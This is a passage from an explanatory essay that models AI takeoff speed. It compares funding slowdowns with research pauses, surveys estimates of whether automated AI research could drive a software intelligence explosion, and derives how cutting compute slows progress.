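The model's best-guess takeoff lasts five years, but in 10,000 simulations with varying inputs the median was 2.9 years, with a tenth of the takeoffs shorter than 0.8 years and a tenth longer than 12.5. The simulations leave out cases in which AI cannot perform all cognitive tasks by 2100. Davidson himself was more uncertain, with a median of three years and a range from 0.3 to 20 years for the middle 80% of outcomes. All these estimates rest on the model's original growth rates, which are outdated, so their structure is more useful than their dates.

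Intermediate systems also affect when takeoff ends. Open Philanthropy estimated that they bring AI able to perform all cognitive tasks about six years nearer, compared with Bio Anchors. A funding slowdown would delay these systems and leave less compute to run them on, though it would not cancel the six years. The delay matters more if there is a wide gap between AI that can do a fifth of the work and AI that can do all of it, because the earlier systems then have many years in which to help. If the gap is narrow, AI moves from partial to full automation almost at once, and there are few intermediate systems to lose.

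### A pause in research has the opposite effect

A shortage of compute, rather than the delay itself, lengthens takeoff. If a company stopped its research but kept buying chips, it would resume with more compute than it had when it stopped, and takeoff could then be shorter than without the delay.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out an example of this while studying how long two rival countries could keep an agreement to pause AI development. Takeoff in Gan's model runs from the Automated Coder to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed it takes 18 months, a figure that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Capability advances at the pace

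pace = research productivity × (research compute)^0.5

which corresponds to a λ of 0.5. The most capable AI does research ten times as fast as the first Automated Coder would with the same compute. Compute doubles every six months whether or not the lab is doing capability research.

A lab that pauses capability research at the Automated Coder therefore has four times as much compute after a year. If it then resumes at full speed, takeoff lasts 11.2 months instead of 18. After a two-year pause, it lasts 6.5 months. A one-year pause delays the end of takeoff by only about five months, because takeoff itself is about seven months shorter.

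Changing the supply of compute in Gan's equations allows a comparison with funding slowdowns. The first three results in the table below come from Gan's papers, and the other three are calculations from the same equations.

| What happens to compute and research | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| No pause, compute doubles every six months | 18.0 months |
| Research pauses for a year at the threshold, compute keeps doubling | 11.2 months |
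| Research pauses for two years at the threshold, compute keeps doubling | 6.5 months |
| Compute is half the usual amount at the threshold, then grows normally | 22.1 months |
| Compute is normal at the threshold, then doubles only every 12 months | 22.5 months |
| Compute is normal at the threshold, then stays frozen | 31.7 months |

The funding slowdowns lengthen takeoff, while the research pauses shorten it. Starting with half the usual compute lengthens takeoff by only about four months, partly because the exponent of 0.5 makes research less sensitive to compute than in the main worked example. Gan's equations also leave out part of the lengthening, because research productivity in them depends on how capable the AI is, not on how much of that capability came from better algorithms. In this model, a lab that reached the threshold by using up its easy software improvements is therefore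 no worse off than one that got there with more chips.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses the same mechanism to show how a late lab could copy the normal schedule with a smaller share of its compute. A lab that starts a year late has four times the compute, so it can repeat the full-speed development path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the difference for safety research or customers. A lab that starts late because it lost funding has no such surplus.

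The difference could also affect how dangerous takeoff is. In Gan's scenario, half the danger comes from time spent at each level of AI capability and half from advances to new levels. Even if safety research achieves nothing, a one-year pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by almost five percentage points, because the lab later spends less time at the dangerous levels. In the same case, permanently restricting capability research to 7.7% of compute stretches takeoff to 30 months and raises the probability by about five points. A funding slowdown is more like that restriction than like the pause. The comparison depends heavily on the assumption that an advance is equally dangerous at any speed. Gan notes that if faster advances are more dangerous, fast catch-up after a pause could add risk.

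All of this takes compute growth as given, which Gan lists as a limitation. A lab that stopped improving its AI for two years might struggle to persuade investors to keep doubling its compute every six months. If they refused, the pause would partly become a funding slowdown, and takeoff might not be much shorter afterwards.

### Does compute pile up when AI takes longer?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, has made a related argument about AI timelines in general. He suggested in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that takeoff might be extremely fast if AI takes a long time to reach the relevant thresholds, because vast amounts of compute would have built up by then. The first methods to cross the thresholds would probably also waste compute, leaving the AI systems plenty of room to improve them.

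In the project's own model, by contrast, shorter timelines go together with faster takeoff. Takeoff accelerates strongly in 17% of all simulations and in 35% of those that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, meaning that each doubling of AI's boost to research takes less than 0.7 times as long as the one before. These figures count only improvements in AI's research taste, which is its skill at choosing experiments and learning from them.

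The model produces this link because some of its uncertain parameters affect progress both before and after full coding automation. For example, if automation gives research a large boost, it does so in both periods. The forecasters also assumed that if AI improves quickly at coding, it probably improves quickly at research taste. A simulation with short timelines is therefore likely to have easy AI progress throughout.

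The correlation across simulations doesn't really contradict Kokotajlo's suggestion, because the two concern different reasons for a delay. The simulations mainly vary how hard AI research is, while Kokotajlo imagines AI taking longer to arrive as people keep adding compute. A funding slowdown changes neither how hard the research is nor how well AI learns research taste, so the correlation is a poor guide to its effect. It does reduce the available compute, which undermines both halves of Kokotajlo's argument. Less compute accumulates, and the company has relied more on efficient algorithms to reach the threshold, so its methods are probably less wasteful.

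In the Full Takeoff Model, the answer also depends on the reason for the delay. Lowering the median estimate of the training compute needed for full automation from about 10^36 to 10^31 FLOP, with 2020 algorithms, makes the median date about ten years earlier and shortens the median takeoff from 2.9 years to 1.7. One reason is that the largest training run still uses a small part of the world's AI chips at that point, so a developer can scale up quickly by taking a larger share. If instead the requirement for full automation stays fixed and the gap between partial and full automation widens, full automation still comes sooner, but takeoff takes longer.

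A forum post, *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, applies the same reasoning to investment. In its simple model, takeoff starts at a fixed level of capability, which the world can reach through spending, better hardware or better software. If spending contributes more of the progress to that level, more software improvements remain for AI to find during takeoff. More spending also buys a larger training computer, which can run more AI researchers once training ends. The post assumes that a 100-fold increase in training investment allows ten times as many AI researchers to run, which produce about three times as much research.

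When investment approaches its limit three times as fast before takeoff, the model's maximum speed of takeoff rises from 24 to 52 OOMs a year. Without the extra AI researchers, it rises only from 25.5 to 28. These enormous speeds are meant as illustrations, and several of the post's parameters are arbitrary, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size. The author also checked the public version of the Full Takeoff Model, where faster growth in compute spending again raised the maximum speed. Both results imply that slower investment growth before the threshold makes takeoff slower, as in the worked example.

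The post makes an exception for long timelines. If spending will reach its maximum before takeoff anyway, investing earlier does not affect the compute available at the threshold or the speed of takeoff. An early funding slowdown would also have no effect on either if investors made up the whole shortfall before takeoff. This matches the worked example, in which a one-year freeze barely lengthens takeoff when the threshold is three orders of magnitude away.

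A reply to the post gives a reason to doubt that slow spending always means slow takeoff. The post treats the room for additional spending as fixed, but global spending on AI chips has been growing, and so has the number of chips a developer could move into one large training run. If a developer holds back while the rest of the world keeps buying, the potential for a sudden increase grows every year. The effect of a funding slowdown therefore depends on how widely it spreads. If only a few AI developers run short of money, the chips still exist, and someone could rent or buy them once AI starts to speed up research. If the whole industry cuts its orders, chip makers build fewer chips and factories, so developers can buy far fewer chips when funding returns.

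## When software can keep improving without more compute

Once a company has automated its research, it can do without further investment only if its AI researchers can keep speeding up progress using the chips it already has. In the calculation of takeoff lengths, this depended on the sign of φ, which equals λ − β. If λ is larger than β, better software lets the company run enough extra AI researchers to more than offset the rising difficulty of further improvements, and progress accelerates without any new chips, which is called a software intelligence explosion.

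Forecasters usually write the condition as a ratio:

r = λ/β > 1

The ratio r is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 1.5, a company that doubles its cumulative research effort doubles its software efficiency one and a half times, which lets it run more than enough AI researchers to double the effort again. If r is 0.75, the efficiency gain is too small to provide the researchers needed for another doubling.

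### Accelerating and fading progress

Suppose λ is 1 and software efficiency first doubles in 12 months. If β is 0.68, r is about 1.5 and each doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the one before. If β is 1.32, r is about 0.76 and each doubling takes 1.25 times as long. The table gives the length of each doubling in months, with compute held constant.

| Doubling | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th | Total |
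|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating (r ≈ 1.5) | 12 | 9.6 | 7.7 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 50 |
| Fading (r ≈ 0.76) | 12 | 15 | 19 | 23 | 29 | 37 | 46 | 57 | 238 |

Eight doublings, which make software 256 times as efficient, take about four years in the accelerating case and 20 in the fading one. If the accelerating sequence went on forever, all the remaining doublings would fit into the next ten months and software efficiency would become infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this, since something would stop the process first, but the sequence could still describe a long stretch of real progress.

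Fading progress can also be very fast for a while. If automation made research eight times as fast at the start, the first doubling would take six weeks instead of a year. Nine doublings, a 512-fold gain, would take a little over three years, and only then would each doubling take about a year again.

Investment stays important in the fading case, where software cannot sustain its own acceleration. If compute keeps growing, software growth eventually settles at r/(1 − r) times the growth of compute, with both measured in OOMs a year. With r at 0.76, software grows about three times as fast as compute. Before automation, the same exponents made it grow only 0.76 times as fast. A company therefore gains more from growing compute after automation than before, and loses more if investors stop paying for that growth.

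### What past research implies about r

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They reason that if efficiency has grown steadily, growth in effort must have just offset the growing difficulty of improving software. If efficiency and effort both tripled every year, for example, r is 1.

*How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, by Davidson and Houlden of the research organisation Forethought (2025), assumes that AI has fully automated AI research. Its central estimate of r, based on the history of computer vision, is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If λ is 1, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last when r is 1.2, 2.8 times as long when r is 0.4, and 0.6 times as long when r is 3.6. The range therefore includes both a rapid explosion and progress that dies out after a few doublings.

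*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) adds a new estimate and compares it with earlier ones. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) covers several fields. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil et al., 2024) uses computer chess, and *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses language models and computer vision.

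| Estimate | Evidence | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several fields | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | language models and computer vision | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

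Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but four of the six ranges extend below it. The λ/β of 0.95 that Whitfill and colleagues used for OpenAI, with experiment compute as the research input, is just as close to 1. Ho and Whitfill have little confidence in numbers like these, including their own. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, they think the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve the evidence.

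Researchers also disagree about what r should measure. In models like Davidson and Houlden's, better software means more copies of the same AI. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, because a company could also make its AI more intelligent. Tadepalli worries instead that such models overstate what extra copies can do. If research effort is a single quantity, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one, so some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than the person who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

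Tadepalli therefore splits the condition in two. AI must need less compute for the research tasks it can already do, because otherwise the company has to spread the same chips over more work as AI learns new tasks. AI must also learn the remaining tasks quickly enough, or the tasks that still need people will limit the pace of research. The slower of these two kinds of progress determines whether research accelerates.

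For the cost of running AI, Tadepalli pools four estimates of efficiency growth and gets about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff grew about 2.4-fold a year, so the return is 1.07, barely above the threshold. For new tasks, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and infers from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. After removing the growth that came from extra compute, Tadepalli gets a return of 3.45, far above the threshold.

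Both conditions hold in 49% of 200,000 simulations with varying inputs. Tadepalli does not present this as the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges only reflect the spread of published evidence. The rate at which AI gets cheaper to run accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined. An explosion happens in 85% of the simulations in the fifth where this rate is fastest and in none of those in the fifth where it is slowest.

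In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) approach the same condition through the capabilities of recent models, measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index. They put the return to research at 1, so progress would sustain itself only if those 4.5 points doubled research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

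The gain so far seems to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Over roughly that period, engineers at Anthropic went from no clear benefit from AI to reporting a fourfold gain in productivity, which is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken an almost twelvefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they expect the gain per point to be rising, so AI might still cross the threshold soon.

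Crossing this threshold once would not guarantee lasting acceleration. AI may be much better at improving some algorithms than others, and Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a temporary growth spurt. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's compute use to zero, total compute use would fall only by half. Some improvements also have a ceiling. For example, if a company's code uses its chips at 50% efficiency, AI can at most double that.

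### Improvements that need larger training runs

All the estimates of r come from years when compute was growing fast, and some of the software improvements may have depended on that growth. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of models with and without individual innovations. They account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more at larger scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and changes that would have helped equally at any scale contributed a factor of only about 2.6.

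That remainder is one of the four estimates Tadepalli pools. Used alone, it would put the return from cheaper AI at about 0.1 instead of 1.07. That is probably too low for a company with today's chips, because the company could still use large-scale improvements that fit the compute it already has. But it suggests that the historical r overstates what researchers can achieve after compute stops growing.

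Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme formula, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. If training compute is 100, improving algorithm quality from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Further improvement adds nothing until the company gets more compute. In that case, if a company froze its spending after automation, its AI researchers could keep improving its algorithms without making its AI more capable.

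A funding slowdown before automation would make this problem worse. The company would reach the threshold with less compute and better algorithms, so it might have less room for improvements that work at its scale.

### Acceleration from better research taste

The AI Futures Project expects a software intelligence explosion, if one happens, to come mainly from better research taste. An AI with better taste gets more out of each experiment, so a company can make the same advance with less compute.

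In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the fastest takeoffs usually include a "taste-only singularity", in which each doubling of AI capabilities takes less time than the last because of improvements in taste alone, without better coding or additional compute. This requires taste to improve quickly enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The condition resembles r > 1, with taste in place of the number of AI researchers.

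In some of the model's simulations, AI goes from fully automating AI research to superintelligence within months. In others, the intelligence explosion stalls and the company needs more compute to continue. With parameters from Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, the step from the Automated Coder to superintelligence takes less than a year in 26% of simulations and less than three years in 43%.

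Lifland's personal estimates are higher, at 30% and 60%. One reason is that AI companies could turn to research that needs more thinking and fewer experiments, which the model leaves out. Another is that AI might automate hardware research, chip production and much of the economy, which would help most in simulations without a taste-only singularity. But automated chip production requires investment in factories, so that part of Lifland's adjustment would be harder to justify in a funding slump.

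Tadepalli's 49% mostly leaves out this route to an explosion. If AI becomes better than the best people at choosing research directions, the model counts this only as greater efficiency at a task AI could already do.

### Whether experiments become the bottleneck

AI researchers have to test their ideas, which takes compute. If labour cannot replace experiments, a company whose compute has stopped growing gains little from a growing AI workforce, however high r is. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Inputs are called complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

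The table shows how much research effort a company gets from more labour if its compute doesn't change. The calculation gives labour and compute equal weight and uses the standard formula for a constant σ. A value of 1 is the effort before the increase in labour.

| σ | Research effort with 10 times the labour | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
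| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the conditions for an explosion at different values of σ. If σ is above 1, λ must still exceed β. If σ is exactly 1, λ multiplied by labour's weight must exceed β, so with equal weights and a λ of 1, β must be below 0.5. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and progress can keep accelerating only if improvements get easier to find over time. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion.

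They estimated σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Over those years, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If labs responded by using much more compute per employee, the two inputs are probably good substitutes. This comparison gave a σ of 2.58, which is easily high enough to allow an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu then considered that experiments may have to grow along with the largest models, because a test on a small model may not show whether an idea works on a large one. They replaced research compute with the number of nearly full-sized experiments a lab could run. Each experiment became more expensive as models grew, even though compute became cheaper. With this change, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. If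 σ is zero, extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

These opposite results are based on only 27 yearly observations, and the data on research compute are especially weak. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every lab always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. A wrong ratio would not distort the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

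The fixed ratio also weakens the finding that σ is close to zero. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the regression can only detect whether labs hired more or fewer staff for a given amount of training compute when relative prices changed. The fixed ratio also implies that the number of full-sized experiments a lab could run stayed the same while staff numbers grew quickly. Labs would have had little reason to hire extra researchers if they were useless without extra experiments, so either the ratio is wrong or σ is above zero.

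Forethought responds to the compute objection by arguing that compute may not limit progress. With more labour, a company can design its experiments more carefully, choose the most promising ones and try ideas on small models first. If results from models a thousandth of the full size are reliable, the same compute can run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu's equations hold the ratio between the size of test models and full models constant, so it doesn't affect whether an explosion happens. But if AI researchers keep getting better at learning from small tests, as better research taste could allow, a fixed stock of chips can run a growing number of useful experiments.

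Tadepalli leaves experiment compute out of the model, so the 49% applies only if experiments don't slow research. That condition matters a great deal after a funding slowdown because, when σ is below 1, the ceiling on research effort is proportional to compute. A company with half the compute has half the ceiling, however many AI researchers it adds.

### How many researchers can work at once

Even with enough compute for experiments, a growing AI workforce may run out of useful ways to divide the work. Two teams that discover the same algorithm achieve no more than one would. In the standard equation, λ allows for some duplication, but doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there are already.

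Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the available tools and methods limit how much research effort can be used at any given time. For example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, implement them and test them, usually several times over.

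Trammell sees two such limits in AI research. The first is that parts of every training run and experiment have to wait for earlier parts to finish. More chips allow more runs in parallel but can't shorten these steps, though faster chips can. The second is coordination, since researchers have to avoid duplicating work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. AI systems may be much easier to coordinate than people because they can start with identical knowledge and share code and records instantly. Trammell therefore expects that automation could bring a large one-time improvement in coordination but not remove the limit.

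The result depends on how quickly better tools and coordination methods raise the limit. If it rises at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual condition on r still determines the outcome. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology itself, a slower explosion still occurs. If it rises only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

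In Trammell's model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. There is almost no evidence on how fast the limit rises. Trammell suggests giving progressively larger groups of AI agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. Researchers could then see when additional agents start to duplicate work, and how much the agents benefit from better coordination tools.

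The limit applies only to gains from having more researchers. AI systems could also become more intelligent or develop better research taste. Trammell thinks future AI teams could think in more varied ways than human teams, although copies of today's models tend to share the same biases.

A limit of this kind would have a mixed effect on a company short of money. If the company already had more AI researchers than it could coordinate, losing some of the chips that run them would barely slow its research. But it also couldn't use a huge AI workforce to make up for experiments it couldn't run.

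### Automated research that learns slowly

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on the forum LessWrong, describes a scenario in which AI automates AI research before compute growth slows, but takeoff still comes many years later. The scenario, from *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), depends on the difference between reasoning and learning. Language models can reason 100 to 1,000 times as fast as people, but with current methods they acquire deep new skills only when someone trains the next model, which takes weeks to months.

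AI systems in this scenario can build their own successors without human help. This saves little time, because most of the delay comes from waiting for training to finish. Smaller models would train faster, but Nesov expects only very large ones, from around 2028 to 2031, to be skilled enough to do the research.

Compute growth then slows for physical reasons. The chip industry has a limited number of skilled workers and of the lithography machines that print advanced chips. From about 2032, companies also retire old chips almost as fast as they install new ones. The AI systems could still invent a faster way of learning, but they have little advantage over people in finding one. The next large increase in compute comes when AI-controlled robots build factories and more robots.

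| Stage in Nesov's scenario | Years |
|---|---|
| AI automates AI research but still learns slowly | 2028–2032 |
| Robots become useful for most kinds of work | 2030–2034 |
| Automated industry can build as much compute as human industry | 2034–2039 |
| Compute has grown about 1,000-fold | 2044–2050 |

The last stage assumes that automated industry doubles in size every year, which gives 1,000-fold growth in ten years. Nesov expects AI systems with that much compute to quickly do research that would have taken centuries at the earlier pace, and to find whatever they still need for a takeoff.

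Nesov presents 2050 as an upper bound and gives about a 50% chance of takeoff by 2032, before compute growth slows. Some readers thought even the slow scenario was too pessimistic about industry. They argued that chip makers have time to expand, and that investors would pay for robot factories before robots became profitable, as they did with AI data centres. Nesov replied that transistors no longer shrink much, so the number of lithography machines limits how much new compute the industry can produce each year.

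Trammell's argument raises a different problem that makes 2050 a less secure upper bound. Nesov assumes that 1,000 times the compute makes each round of model-building 1,000 times as fast, so a three-month training run would have to finish in about two hours. But much of a training run consists of steps that must happen in sequence, and more chips would not speed these up nearly that much. AI systems could run many more experiments at once but might still have to wait a long time for each new generation of models.

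The scenario also depends on AI automating research before compute growth slows. Nesov expects the necessary models to arrive only shortly before the industry reaches its physical limits, so a funding slowdown in the late 2020s could slow compute growth before those models exist. Companies might then be unable to afford models large enough to automate research, which would also delay the robot industry that is supposed to restore compute growth.

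## What losing compute costs before and after automation begins

Losing compute could hurt a company more after AI systems take over most of its research than before, because AI researchers need chips to run at all. The company might depend less on investors in other ways, since it needs fewer salaried researchers and better software lets it run more AI researchers on the same chips.

A 2026 analysis using the AI Futures Project's model estimated that if a company lost 90% of its compute, takeoff would be about six times slower in the median case, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. If the cut came two years before the Automated Coder, the median slowdown would be about five times. So automation does not make the company less sensitive to the loss, at least in proportion to the speed it would otherwise have had.

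### The design of the comparison

The analysis covers the compute a company uses for experiments, running AI researchers and training frontier models, but not the chips that serve customers. A tenfold cut reduces each of the three uses to a tenth, although a real company might lose a little less by protecting the use that mattered most.

The comparison starts with a company that has just reached some milestone. On one path, its compute and staff stay at their current level. On the other, its compute drops to a tenth of that level and stays there. The slowdown factor, N, is the time the company takes to reach a later milestone on the second path divided by the time it takes on the first.

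Compute does not grow on either path, so N measures only the effect of having fewer chips. A company whose compute kept growing would finish sooner than a company on either path, and the delay compared with that company would be longer than N.

If compute had been growing 2.6-fold a year, a freeze of about two years and five months would leave the same gap as a tenfold cut. The analysis therefore also gives a rough idea of how takeoff would go for a company that reached the same milestone with a tenth of the compute it would have had.

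### Why new software should not upgrade old training

The formula E = C × S works poorly when compute falls suddenly. In the Full Takeoff Model, *GATE* and the original version of the AI Futures Project's model, C is a stock, the total compute a developer has used for training so far. A funding cut reduces a flow, the compute the developer can use for training each year, but doesn't reduce that total.

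Suppose a company has used 100 units of compute on training with software of efficiency 1, so its effective compute is 100. It was about to use another 100 units this year, but a cut leaves it with 10. Its researchers have also just doubled its software's efficiency.

Modeling the cut by dividing the stock by ten in E = C × S overstates the damage, because the company still has its best model and can keep improving it. Under this method, effective compute drops from 100 to 10 before the software improvement, as if the company had deleted that model and had to retrain it on the smaller budget.

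The other method keeps the existing stock of 100 units and adds the 10 new ones. Effective compute becomes 110 × 2 = 220, so the company's capability more than doubles in a year with hardly any training. This method understates the damage from losing compute because it applies the new software to training that finished before that software existed.

The 2026 analysis instead multiplies each unit of compute by the software efficiency at the time the company uses it. The old training still counts for 100, and the new training adds 10 × 2 = 20, for a total of 120. Without the cut, the new training would have added 200, for a total of 300. The cut therefore reduces the company's gain to a tenth of what it would have been.

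This method treats AI progress as a single training run that never restarts, which understates the disadvantage of having less compute. Real developers sometimes have to train a model from scratch, for example to change its architecture, and regaining the same effective compute takes far longer with a tenth of the chips. A tenfold cut would therefore probably slow takeoff somewhat more than the analysis estimates.

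### Deriving the slowdown

Let T be the compute a company spends on training each year. Effective compute then grows by T × S a year, and its proportional growth rate is

growth of E = T × S / E

A tenfold cut in T immediately reduces this growth rate tenfold. But software keeps improving, so each remaining unit of compute achieves more, and progress partly recovers. The recovery ends when E grows as fast as S, because the ratio S/E then stops changing.

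We can find how far progress recovers by comparing the two paths at the same level of effective compute. The cut divides compute by k and research effort by m, and progress ends up N times as slow. The growth equation holds on both paths only if the company with less compute has software k/N times as efficient as on the path without the cut.

Its software improves more slowly for two reasons. Research effort is m times lower, and the better software has used up more of the easy improvements, which slows progress by a further factor of (k/N)^β. Together these give

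N = m × (k/N)^β

and solving for N gives

N = (m × k^β)^(1/(1+β))

For a tenfold cut in compute, k is 10. If research effort falls with the square root of compute, m is about 3.2, and with β at 1, N is about 5.6, close to the median in the simulations. At any given capability, the company with less compute has software about 1.8 times as efficient as the other company's.

If β is zero, past improvements don't make new ones harder, and N equals m, or 3.2. The company can fully adapt its software to its smaller stock of chips, so slower research is its only setback. If β is very large, N approaches 10. The company can then barely improve its software, so it has to wait nearly ten times as long to do the same amount of training.

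The next table applies the formula to smaller cuts as well, again assuming that research effort falls with the square root of compute.

| Cut in compute | β = 0 | β = 0.3 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To a half | 1.4 times slower | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| To a quarter | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| To a tenth | 3.2 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 7.5 |

Most of the uncertainty about N in the simulations comes from not knowing how fast software is improving today. The other important parameter is how strongly software progress responds to experiment compute, which the AI Futures Project estimated by polling AI researchers. If m is 3.2, β must be about 0.1 for N to be 3.5, and about 4 for N to be 8. METR's simplified model puts β between 0.3 and 1, so the slowest cases would be hard to explain unless research depends on compute more strongly than a square root implies.

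The formula gives the slowdown once progress has recovered as far as it can, and the slowdown is larger until then. Suppose that without the cut, better AI researchers exactly offset the growing difficulty of research, so software and effective compute both grow by one OOM a year. With m at 3.2 and β at 1, progress is 10 times slower immediately after the cut, 7.2 times slower a year later and 6.3 times slower after two years. The first OOM takes 6.2 years instead of one. The first tenth of an OOM takes ten months instead of five weeks, which is 8.5 times as long. A company close to the end of takeoff would therefore be slowed by a larger factor than the formula gives.

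### Why automation doesn't soften the loss

With median parameters, the slowdown in the AI Futures Project's model varies only from 5.2 to about 6, depending on how capable the AI is when the company loses its compute. This is partly because the size of the cut and β, a property of the research, are the same at every stage in the formula, so automation can change N only through m, the loss of research effort.

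There is good reason to expect m to rise, because a company that loses most of its chips after automation loses AI researchers as well as experiments, whereas before automation it would still have its human researchers. One forecaster estimates that a fivefold cut in compute would slow algorithmic progress by a factor of about 2 with a fixed group of human researchers, and by about 3.5 if AI did all the research.

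The first figure comes from assuming that progress depends on the square root of compute, since 5^0.5 is about 2.2. In the second case, the company can also run only a fifth as many AI researchers in parallel, though each thinks as fast as before. This raises the exponent to 0.75 and the slowdown to 3.3. The forecaster rounded this up because experiments may matter more under full automation.

These figures cover only software progress. Putting them into the formula with β set to 1 gives an overall slowdown of about 3.2 times before automation and 4.2 times after it. The gap is narrower than for software alone because the loss of training compute is the same in both cases.

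In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), losing compute slows research for a different reason. Once experiments are the bottleneck, losing most of the AI coders matters little, but the company can run only a tenth as many experiments.

Whether labour can replace experiments matters less for a loss of compute after automation than it does for a software intelligence explosion. Before automation, a company short of chips could hire people to plan its experiments more carefully. Once AI does all the research, experiments and researchers both run on the company's chips, so a 90% cut in compute reduces both to a tenth. Even if they are excellent substitutes, the company has no spare supply of either.

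Losing compute could do less damage at every stage if researchers can make progress with small experiments. Three of the largest algorithmic advances are the transformer (the architecture behind today's language models), mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network at a time) and multi-query attention (which saves memory when a model runs). Researchers first developed all three with roughly 10^19 FLOP, which is about an hour on one H100 and about seven orders of magnitude less than a frontier training run. A company left with a tenth of its compute could still run enormous numbers of experiments that size. But large single advances are probably easier to spot in small tests than the many modest ones that make up the rest of software progress. The forecaster who pointed out how little compute these three advances took still expects the fivefold cut to slow research by a factor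 of two to 3.5.

The same relationship should work in reverse when compute increases. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* uses an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. The post applies this estimate to the project's proposal that the United States and China pause software progress around 2030 while continuing to build compute. If the agreement broke down after compute had grown about 100-fold by 2033, an explosion would go 25 times as fast. After another 100-fold increase by 2040, it would go about 600 times as fast.

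The 600-fold figure assumes the relationship holds across four orders of magnitude of compute. The 2026 analysis treats a constant response to compute as an approximation even across one. Training steps that must happen in sequence would also stop progress from speeding up 600-fold, however many chips the two countries had. The estimate needs much less extrapolation for a cut to a half or a tenth of the compute.

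### Labour and compute in a simpler model

METR's simplified model makes it easier to see how much of the acceleration comes from automation and how much from more compute. It has eight parameters, while the AI Futures Project's model has 33. Software efficiency follows the equation

growth of S = (L/(1−f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

Here L is the number of human researchers and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, which is why the formula divides by 1−f. The exponents α and ζ measure how strongly research output responds to labour and compute, respectively.

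The automated share depends on effective compute:

f = 1 / (1 + (E_half/E)^v)

E_half is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation rises with capability. Across the model's range for v, going from 50% to 73% automation requires 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute, and going from 50% to 90% requires 27 to about 10,000 times as much.

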